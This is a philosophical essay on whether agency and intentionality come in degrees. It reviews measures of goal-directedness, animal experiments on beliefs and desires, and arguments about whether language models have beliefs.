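Dung holds that one system literally has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Otherwise, we can say only that it has more agency in a particular respect. He also thinks that nothing can score above zero on the other dimensions without some goal-directedness. A bacterium has a little goal-directedness. A table has none, and neither does a pocket calculator, because there is no state that it keeps seeking.

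This rule has the odd consequence that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, does not literally have more agency than a bacterium. Dung says that such people lack efficacy but score highly on everything else, and a bacterium has some efficacy. He can still say that the person has far more agency in planning and in acting for reasons. But the example shows that his profiles don't measure how far something is an intentional subject, because losing the ability to move does not make anyone less of a believer. Dung leaves open whether his dimensions capture what agency really is or are just useful for comparing systems.

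### Weighing a goal against a simpler explanation

Dennett's criterion suggests that intentionality could be measured, without choosing weights, by calculating how well a goal predicts what something does. For example, suppose a creature on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and there is food to the east. Each step has a 0.8 probability of being east on the hypothesis that the creature wants the food, and 0.25 on the hypothesis that it moves at random. Six steps east in a row are then (0.8 ÷ 0.25)⁶, or about 1,074, times as likely if it wants the food as if it moves at random.

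By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply her earlier odds by that number. If she thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now favour the food hypothesis by about 1,074 to 1. If she started with odds of a thousand to one against it, she should now think the two about equally likely.

Suppose she considers another hypothesis, that some mechanism makes the creature go east 80% of the time wherever the food is. This predicts the six steps equally well, so they give her no reason to prefer the food hypothesis. She has learned only that the creature probably isn't moving at random. She could distinguish the two hypotheses by moving the food to the west. If the creature then steps west, that step had a probability of 0.8 under the food hypothesis but only about 0.067 under the mechanism hypothesis, assuming the mechanism divides the remaining 20% equally among the other three directions.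 The step therefore favours the food hypothesis by 12 to 1, and a second step west would make it 144 to 1.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a comparison of this kind to calculate the probability that something is an agent. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by what it tries to achieve. If an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then

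*P*(agent | record) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*).

*G* is the average probability of the recorded behaviour under the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. *D* is the same average for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle usually takes one of the best steps towards a particular balloon. Under each device hypothesis, it responds only to its last move and what is directly in front of it. Even with only these two inputs, there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

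| What the triangle did | Result |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

These results measure how strongly the evidence supports agency, not degrees of agency. An observer who is 99.9% sure that a mouse is an agent has not learned how much of an agent it is. The triangle that took the roundabout route reached its balloon less efficiently than the one that went straight there, but the odds that it was an agent were much higher. Its balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route was strong evidence of a goal. The random triangle was neither pursuing a goal nor following a device's rule. Both kinds of hypothesis predicted its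 movement badly, and the agent hypotheses did slightly worse.

The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device hypotheses did better if agents had to stick to one goal, but far worse if agents could change goals. Another triangle seemed to want to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues think it stops seeming like an agent once we notice that it just turns whenever a wall is in front of it. This is an application of Bennett's unity condition, because a simple rule is a rival explanation to the goal.

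They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the rule for when it starts heating is about as simple as the goal of keeping the temperature near its setting. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves also just responds to the current board, but describing how it does so would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

In principle, the device hypotheses could include every possible computer program. Some of these would work out the best way to reach a goal, so any agent would also be a device. A goal could then explain the behavior better by at most a fixed amount, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. This helps the goal hypotheses but makes the answer depend partly on how much computing the observer is prepared to do.

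### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a probability. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random:

1. Describe the goal by a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number.
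2. For each level of success the system could have, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything else about how the system works.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score for guessing at random.

For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

MEG = max over *β* of E[ln *p*(*d*)] − ln(1/*n*), where *p*(*d*) = e^(*βU*(*d*)) ÷ Σ e^(*βU*(*d*′)).

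Here *d* is the option the system takes, E is the average over its actual choices, and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. The number *β* represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. The system chooses at random when *β* is 0 and almost always chooses the best option when *β* is high.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let *U* be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has *β* = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 of going towards the cheese. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of about 0.69, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of about 0.69, because its behaviour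 depends just as closely on where the cheese is, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark the difference.

This looks more like a degree, but it is hard to compare across systems. The highest possible score for one choice among *n* options is ln *n*, so having more options allows a higher score. Suppose a rat chooses among four directions, takes the correct one 85% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. It scores about 0.80, more than the mouse that never makes a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than behaving randomly, and a choice among more options can provide more evidence. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a target area on a grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the target larger, the agent's score for aiming at it fell, even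 though the agent still behaved perfectly, because more ways of moving would now have reached the target.

The score also depends on what the investigator measures. If she allows goals about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because it can count as wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goals by the text it produces would be uninformative. If she leaves out what a system actually pursues, the score may be far too low. Two systems that behave almost identically can also get very different scores if one early difference takes them into different surroundings.

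A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. This seems right for a stone that supposedly wants cheese, but Strawson's weather watchers, who long for the sun but cannot affect the weather, would also score 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from difficulties like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and whether it would still want the cheese if it had to wait. As with Davidson's dog and the oldest tree, the same behaviour may fit many goals. They also imagine two mice, each choosing its move based on what it expects the other to do. A model that treats only one mouse as an agent can't represent this, and models that include both quickly become too large to compute. They argue that such measures show how well a model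 fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

Their examples show that a score means little unless we know the goal and the alternatives behind it, but not that the score is subjective. Once an investigator has specified the mouse's options, the possible outcomes and the rival hypotheses, how well each hypothesis predicts the mouse's behavior is a fact about the mouse and its surroundings, as Dennett says about the intentional stance. But the investigator cannot use MEG to get a single number for how goal-directed the mouse is in general.

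Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell which task a network had learned from its internal settings. The programs did no better than chance. This shows that the settings of networks with the same task can differ a great deal, but it is weak evidence about goals in general. A better method might have told the two kinds of network apart, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede, and networks that sort points into two groups don't pursue goals in the way a mouse does.

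### Scoring behaviour for regulators

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a score that would help developers and regulators decide how closely to supervise an AI system. By "intentionality" they mean behaving like something that acts with intent. Their proposed test scores five aspects of behaviour from 0 to 4: purpose (*P*), foresight (*F*), volition (*V*), temporal commitment (*T*) and coherence (*C*). Volition means starting actions without being told to, and temporal commitment means sticking to a plan over time. The overall score is

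(*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) ÷ 5.

Scores below 1 put a system at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 start at those scores, and level 4 starts at 3.6.

Unlike the measures built on prediction, this test doesn't compare a goal with a simpler mechanism. A system that kept to its plan because of one fixed rule could score as well on temporal commitment as one that weighed new evidence at every step. The test also brings back the problem of weights. A system that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, averages 3.2, while one that scores 3 on everything averages 3.0. Both are at level 3, although the first doesn't anticipate the consequences of anything it does. Equal weights may also count persistence twice, because keeping to a goal despite distractions raises the score for purpose, and keeping to a plan despite disturbances raises the score for temporal commitment.

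Chiappetta and Mahari avoid some of these problems by also using the separate scores. If a system is persistent and takes the initiative but has little foresight, they suggest limiting how long it can work unsupervised. They have not yet tried the test on real systems, and they don't know how far different raters would agree. Disagreement would matter near the boundaries, where one extra point on one aspect can raise the average from 3.4 to 3.6 and move a system up a level. They call the thresholds provisional and don't claim that these mark real divisions between kinds of minds. A regulator can still use them, just as a legislature can set a minimum driving age without assuming that teenagers change suddenly at that age.

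## Animal experiments that test the conditions separately

According to the argument for degrees, a creature can meet one condition for having beliefs and desires without meeting another. Bennett supported this with imaginary animals. Experimenters can look for such cases in real animals by changing either what an action leads to or how much the animal wants the result.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a rule for such experiments that they had proposed five years earlier in *The Intentionality of Animal Action*. Investigators should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if they have evidence that it results rationally from a belief that the action brings about some outcome and a desire for that outcome. This gives two tests:

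- The belief test: the action depends on whether it causes the outcome. If pressing a lever stops producing food, or starts to prevent it, the animal should stop pressing.
- The desire test: the action depends on how much the animal currently values the outcome. If the food loses its appeal, the animal should press less.

The belief test checks for a narrow form of sensitivity to evidence, and the desire test for a form of sensitivity to changes in what the animal wants.

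### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, trained forty hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup. Each chick then had to reach the cup along a narrow alley, where a machine moved the cup whenever the chick moved. For twenty chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick walked 2 cm towards the cup, the cup retreated 4 cm, so the gap grew by 2 cm. If the chick walked 2 cm away, the cup followed and the gap shrank by 2 cm. For the other twenty, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so walking towards it worked but took longer. For half the chicks in each group, the visible surroundings moved with the cup.

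Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and then ten more with the machine switched off.

| What moved, and how far | Trials on which chicks reached the cup | The same chicks with the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings, twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| Cup alone, twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup and surroundings, half as far | 94% | 96% |
| Cup alone, half as far | 99% | 100% |

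The chicks kept running after a cup that moved away when they ran towards it. They easily reached a cup that stayed still, so weakness or lack of hunger does not explain their failure. Heyes and Dickinson think such running fails the belief test, since a chick that ran because it believed running would get it food should have learned that it would not.

Hershberger interprets the result differently. He thinks a chick can choose which object to get closer to, but that its legs then move automatically to make that object loom larger. On his account, the chick has something like a goal but no flexible belief about how to reach it, which is the kind of separation the argument for degrees predicts.

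One of the chicks whose surroundings moved with the cup did much better than the rest. It held its head up and shuffled sideways until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away, as the others did. The experiment also provides little evidence about adult hens, because the chicks lived in boxes that were dark for all but five minutes of every hour and were only two weeks old when it ended.

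Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, made it even harder to attribute approach to a learned belief. They force-fed chicks from hatching, so that the birds never got food or water by approaching it. The chicks still approached and pecked at a lit key that signalled food or water, but not at one that signalled sand.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff argued that a chick in Hershberger's experiment, which gets food on about 30% of its attempts, might reasonably go on believing that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply by citing a single pigeon. A light had always signalled food, and the pigeon had come to peck at the light. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. Pecking died out, because the light no longer signalled food. Once the pecking stopped, the light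 signalled food again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

Pecking was never rewarded, so occasional rewards could not have kept up a belief that pecking works. The pecking returned because *not* pecking had succeeded, which is the opposite of what such a belief would lead us to expect. This answer is good for the pigeon but applies less directly to the chicks, some of which did get food while running about. When only the cup moved, the chicks improved at first and then got worse. This resembles the pigeon's cycle, but Hershberger attributes it to a conflict between going to the shiny tape and going to the cup.

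### Rats that pressed less for food they had come to dislike

Rats can pass the desire test. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested them in three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received a second food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, by pairing that food with illness. They gave a control group an aversion to the free food instead.
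3. Both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

In each of two experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed the lever less than the control group did. A general loss of appetite would not explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion. Pressing produced nothing in the final stage, so the rats could not have learned then that it now led to something unpleasant. If they had only learned to press whenever they saw the lever, the illness should have made no difference. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food.

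It is less clear that the rats understood pressing as a cause. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) distinguish learning which outcome follows an action from the question of how animals learn by intervening in the world. A rat might expect pellets after a press, much as people expect thunder after lightning, without understanding that the press produces the pellets.

A rat can also fail the desire test because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. Making a rat thirsty instead of hungry is an obvious way to change how much it wants sugar water. Dickinson and a colleague found that this affected pressing for sugar water only if the rats had previously tasted both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience did not change their pressing, although nothing had disturbed what they knew about the lever. Heyes and Dickinson use this example to warn against concluding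 too quickly that an action does not come from beliefs and desires.

### The same press after long training

In 1982 Adams reported that sensitivity to the value of food can disappear with practice. Rats that had pressed a lever for 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets had been paired with illness. Rats that had pressed for 500 went on pressing about as much as rats with no aversion. Psychologists usually call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit.

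Adams compared different groups of rats, but *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes tests of the same thirteen rats after one training session and again after six. After one session, the rats pressed the lever less for a food if they had just eaten their fill of it. This effect disappeared rapidly with further sessions.

The tests seem to classify actions rather than animals, since it would be absurd to say that these rats stopped being intentional subjects during the week. The rat's early presses depend on what it wants and its later ones do not, though its other behaviour may still do so. Like Ben, who knows that the bridge is closed and drives towards it anyway, the rat may have kept its belief about the lever without using it. The desire test alone cannot distinguish an unused belief from a lost one. Hurley, in *Making sense of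 animals*, describes animals as occupying "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting in some contexts only.

This complicates the idea of a profile of conditions. It is better to score an animal by what it can do in favourable circumstances than by what it typically does. If we scored typical behaviour, months of pressing the same lever would make a rat less of an intentional subject, and years of driving the same route would do the same to a commuter, which seems wrong. But if we score what an animal can do, a single failure, such as the chicks', shows little about its profile until experimenters have tried other actions and settings.

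The results with rats also depend on more than practice. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect of long training as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but other findings are less tidy:

- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats failed the desire test after two or eight sessions of training and passed it after sixteen. They failed again after extended training.
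- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressing for alcohol still passed after at least 100 sessions. The reward came after a certain number of presses, which varied around an average.
- In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats that had practised a five-step sequence twice a day showed no sign of habit.
- In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats passed when food became available about every 90 seconds and failed when it did so about every 15. In that first experiment, however, the second arrangement also gave them far more food.

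The effect has been harder to find in people. In the original human experiment, volunteers spent one or three days pressing keys for chocolates or corn chips, then ate one of the foods until they were full. Only those trained for three days seemed to keep pressing for the food they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in several laboratories and found no overall effect of longer training, though an exploratory analysis suggested that it might have made less stressed participants more habitual.

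One explanation is that highly stressed volunteers were already acting out of habit after brief training. *The evaluation of devaluation* proposes that the experimenters had failed to make the rewards unattractive, so people who kept pressing may still have wanted them. That study replaced the food with money and again found no effect of training. In the three experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, when pressing began to make a reward less likely, people with three days' practice slowed down as much as those who had practised less. It is therefore uncertain how easily laboratory practice alone can make a person fail either test.

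Habits in animals can fail both tests, so they do not show that the two conditions separate. Better evidence comes from rats that approach a lever that appears as a signal of food, although touching it gets them nothing. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, some of these rats touched the lever less when they were full of the food, but only after extended training. Their behaviour therefore depended on the value of food that it did nothing to produce. The statistical evidence was weak in places, and the effect of extended training was the opposite of what Adams found. But if the result holds up, an animal's action can depend on what it wants without depending on a belief that the action will get it.

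### Whether the tests are too narrow

Allen and Bekoff also object to the whole approach. They argue that nobody can test a belief on its own, because an experimenter can always adjust some other assumption instead. They think the tests pay too little attention to how the animal evolved and how it lives. They also doubt that mental states affect behaviour only through reasoning about means and ends. A bird's "search image" of its prey or a bee's map of its surroundings might be about something even if no action based on it passed the tests.

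Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive and say they never claimed otherwise. They worry more that no result will ever count against ascribing beliefs. People find it natural to explain what cats do by ascribing beliefs to them, but they also find it natural to explain sunflowers turning to the light this way. Someone who takes beliefs to be real states therefore needs to say when such an explanation is unacceptable.

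Heyes and Dickinson also have good reason to use strange environments. Evolution tends to fit an animal's behaviour to its usual surroundings, so it will look sensible there whether or not the animal reasons. An observer can see whether the animal adjusts only when the usual connections fail, as they did for the chicks. This justifies relying on actions that pass the tests, but it does not show that an animal whose actions fail has no states that are about anything. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could recognise such states without rational action, but the lack of an answer might only mean that the states are hard to detect.

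In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, Allen argues against defining intentionality before doing the experiments. Early chemists picked out gold by its colour, density and hardness, and learned about its atomic structure by comparing samples. If they had defined gold by those properties, they would have ruled out in advance that it might come in more than one form. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that purposive action comes in at least two kinds, because no single model fits every case. Allen's approach lets investigators use the belief and desire tests without assuming that they pick out the only kind of intentionality.

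### What would show that a monkey wants to be believed

Neither test measures whether an animal has beliefs about beliefs. Dennett ranks such abilities as orders of intentionality. A first-order subject has beliefs and desires, but none about anyone's mental states. A second-order subject also has beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires. A third-order subject might want others to believe that it wants something.

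Vervet monkeys give a particular call when they see a leopard, and other vervets respond by running into the trees. On what Bennett labels the "low" reading, the caller wants the others to climb, which takes only first-order intentionality. On the "high" reading, the caller wants them to believe that a leopard is near, which takes second-order intentionality. A single call fits both readings. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, calls one-off episodes uninterpretable, so observers need to know the range of situations in which a monkey calls.

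As Bennett pointed out, calls to monkeys already in the trees are not enough to identify the caller's aim, since the caller may want them to stay there. Observers could learn more by also recording whether the hearer has seen the leopard. The table gives the predictions for a caller that has only one of the three aims and calls only when it thinks the call is needed.

| The hearer | Caller wants it to climb | Caller wants it in a tree, by climbing or staying | Caller wants it to believe a leopard is near |
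|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, has not seen the leopard | Calls | Calls | Calls |
| On the ground, has seen it but not moved | Calls | Calls | Silent |
| In a tree, has not seen it | Silent | Calls | Calls |
| In a tree, has seen it | Silent | Calls if the hearer may come down | Silent |

The second row is the most informative because a caller that cares only where its companion is has a reason to call, while one that cares only what its companion believes does not. But a monkey might stay silent just because its companion is facing the leopard. To rule this out, observers would need cases in which companions had learned of the leopard in different ways, such as by seeing it, smelling it or hearing another monkey's call. If the caller stayed silent in all these cases, and the cases had nothing simpler in common than that the companion already knew, the high reading would be justified.

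According to field reports, vervets keep calling after the whole group has seen the predator, which counts against the high reading for vervets. That reading looks more promising for chimpanzees. Crockford and colleagues (2012) put model snakes in the path of wild chimpanzees in Uganda, and the chimpanzees called more when their companions seemed unaware of the snake. The callers may have been tracking what their companions knew, or responding to some sign in how their companions behaved.

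### Apes watching someone with a false belief

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. After the man left, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then ran away. When the man came back to search, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. They tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen the figure, as if they expected him to act on a false belief.

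If apes understand false beliefs, Davidson is wrong that only creatures with language have the concept of belief. But an ape that relied only on the generalization that people look for things where they last saw them would make the same glances, and a child who relied on it would give the right answer about Maxi's chocolate. Heyes suggested, more simply, that colours and movements in the film drew the apes' attention to one side, without the apes thinking about the man's mind at all.

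Kano and colleagues (2019) made Heyes's explanation less plausible. Each ape first tried to look through one of two barriers that seemed identical from a distance, but close up one was opaque and the other transparent. All the apes then watched a film in which a man stood behind a similar barrier while someone moved the object he wanted. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque anticipated that he would search in the wrong place. Both groups saw the same film, so its colours and movements cannot explain why they responded differently. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see.

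That still falls short of showing that they have the concept of belief. An ape might track what someone has and hasn't seen without understanding that the person has a false belief. Looking-time methods also have problems, since several laboratories have failed to replicate similar results with human children and adults. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) measured pointing instead. Three bonobos could point to the cup that hid a treat, and they pointed more often and more quickly when their human partner had not seen where it was. This is better evidence that the bonobos tracked ignorance, and they acted on it, but the experiment did not involve a false belief.

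### The wasp that was supposed to be a machine

People can also be too quick to deny beliefs to animals. Philosophers, including Dennett, have often told the story of a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version she repeats this as many as forty times in a row, which is supposed to show that her seemingly thoughtful behaviour is merely mechanical.

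Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its sources and found that it leaves out inconvenient observations. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did report the forty repetitions, but he also found wasps elsewhere that gave up the inspection after two or three interruptions and took the cricket straight in. Later observers also found that wasps varied. The forty repetitions therefore cannot show that digger wasps in general are unable to change course. But giving up the inspection doesn't show that the wasps had beliefs, since a simple process could make a repeated response fade.

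## Language models tested against the conditions

Observers of wasps and apes have to infer beliefs from behaviour, because the animals can't describe what they believe. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pose nearly the opposite problem. They readily produce first-person statements about beliefs and desires, but they have no bodies or evolutionary history, and in an ordinary conversation they do little except produce text.

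A language model continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of writing, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. Since people with beliefs and desires wrote the training text, a model might sound as if it has beliefs just by continuing text well. Fluent talk is therefore weak evidence of belief, and it makes sense to check each condition for intentionality separately.

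### Quasi-beliefs, and what has them

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to discuss what models "believe" without first settling whether they really believe anything. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it believed that it is raining. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. Chalmers uses the interpretivist's test for belief without claiming that whatever passes it has beliefs. Dennett would say that thoroughly interpretable quasi-beliefs are simply beliefs, while Searle could accept that a chatbot has thousands of quasi-beliefs and still deny that it believes anything.

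A quasi-belief is therefore not the same as a partial belief. Juliet's in-between belief in racial equality falls short of the usual pattern for that belief, whereas Chalmers's definition allows a system to fit the pattern perfectly and still have only a quasi-belief. Block's list machine would have a full set of quasi-beliefs.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has quasi-beliefs or actual beliefs. Someone who only wants to predict the model's next answer can safely put this off. The delay matters more to someone asking whether a model can be well or badly off, if that depends on whether it really wants anything.

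Quasi-beliefs also need an owner. According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four candidates:

- The model itself, such as GPT-4o, which can take part in a great many conversations at once.
- The hardware that is running it.
- A virtual instance, meaning a running copy of the model that may be spread over several machines.
- A thread, which lasts through a single conversation and carries its memory.

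Chalmers takes the subject to be the thread, or individual conversation. Suppose Ann and Bob tell the same model their names in separate conversations, and it calls one user Ann and the other Bob. If the model were a single subject, it would seem to hold inconsistent beliefs about who its user is, but each thread is consistent. Moving Ann's conversation to another machine halfway through would not change how anyone interpreted it, which counts against treating the hardware as the subject.

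Congdon thinks the search for a physical location is fruitless, but the choice of owner affects how to test for coherence. If a model defends a claim in one conversation and attacks it in another, there may be one incoherent subject or two coherent ones. The conversations are not fully separate subjects, however, since they all draw on what the model learned in training, such as that Paris is in France.

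### Arguments that models have beliefs

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether models have the inner representations and the dispositions to act that folk psychology requires. There is some good evidence of representations. For example, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) reports that researchers have worked out the position of the pieces in a game of Othello from the internal states of a model processing the moves. On dispositions, Goldstein and Levinstein think the main issue is whether a model's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find models' behaviour in games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence of the rich plans that having beliefs and desires requires.

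One sceptical objection is that a system that receives only text cannot understand anything about the world beyond the text. Philosophers have answered this in two ways. Some hold that a word can refer to something because of facts outside its user's head, which would let models refer to things they have never perceived. Others hold that a state gets its meaning from its role among other internal states, and a model's states could have such roles without senses or a body.

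A sceptic might compare a model to a library, whose books refer to things only because their authors did. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises the problem that models can use new names to refer to things. If a model invents a name, the name can't have got its reference from an earlier author. The paper argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the details of the model's workings do, and that interpretivists should count this as direct evidence that models have such states. Anyone who thinks interpretivism might be true should then become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs. How much more depends on how likely they think interpretivism is, so the argument gives Searle, who rejects it, almost no reason to change his mind.

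Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini make a stronger case for language agents, which combine a model with a written memory and written plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one such agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents consult their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that what matters on both interpretivism and the behavioural version of dispositionalism is how the agent is disposed to act across a range of circumstances. An agent that keeps its plan for the party and fits its other activities around it does much better by this standard than a chatbot that answers one question.

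The agent's memory also looks like a literal "belief box", since it contains sentences that the program retrieves and uses. A stored sentence isn't a belief just because it is there, any more than a sentence in a diary is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask what the sentence does. An experimenter could find out by changing the date of the party in memory and checking whether the agent's invitations, shopping and other plans all changed to match.

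### Why sampling may not be choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no system of this kind is a genuine agent. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions is morally responsible for them.
2. Such commitment requires original intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
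3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither original intentionality nor the ability to take their actions as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

Most of his support for the fourth step comes from how models produce text. A model calculates probabilities, and the software samples from them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet points out that this variation comes from chance and not from a decision between alternatives. He adds that models that write out their reasoning first still produce tokens the same way. If such a model generates several solutions and selects the most common one, it has not weighed them as competing reasons. A model might also write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as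 its own view.

Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but sampling is not essential to these systems. Developers can set the software to always pick the most probable token. The model's answers then stop varying, but no one becomes more or less inclined to call it an agent. Keshet's argument therefore rests on the claim that calculating probabilities for tokens leaves no room for states that mean anything to the system. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to a similar claim by arguing that it confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection rewarded humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A system trained to predict text might likewise do better if it kept track of which sentences are true.

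Keshet answers Dennett by saying that the intentional stance is a way to predict a system's behavior and doesn't show what mental states it has. This states the disagreement clearly but gives Dennett no new reason to change his view. Against functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, Keshet says that matching input and output is not enough, but most functionalists also care about what happens in between. His conclusion is also narrower than it may look, because a model could be incapable of commitment and still believe that Paris is in France, unless Keshet is right that it lacks original intentionality altogether. Many people think toddlers and dogs have beliefs, even though they are not morally responsible for what they do.

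### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Ramsey proposed measuring people's credences by the bets they would accept. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that payment might not affect its behavior if they could. But researchers can read every number inside the model, change any of them, and run it again from the same starting point, which they cannot do with a rat. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

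The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program whose only input is the model's internal numbers as the model processes a sentence. Researchers train the probe to tell true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether a probe has detected something like belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled questions that the model should know about, the probe's readings are mostly true | Over 80% correct on simple facts in one test, but 40–60% after the testers added sentences with "not" |
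| Coherence | Readings fit together and survive rephrasing | Two methods gave unreliable readings for negated sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for every subject | Weak evidence against: even positive and negative sentences about cities seem to need different readings |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Testable for simple questions by altering the representation, but no general test exists |

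The fall in accuracy shows why no single standard is enough. A probe that classifies "Paris is the capital of France" correctly but misclassifies "Paris is not the capital of France" is probably detecting something other than truth, such as which words usually go together. Other properties are harder to separate from truth, because nearly every settled fact researchers might use for testing is also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners. A probe could detect one of those properties instead and still do well on both accuracy and coherence.

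Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use condition with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers find the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Outside such simple cases, researchers need some idea of what the model is trying to do, because an honest system and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but will write different things.

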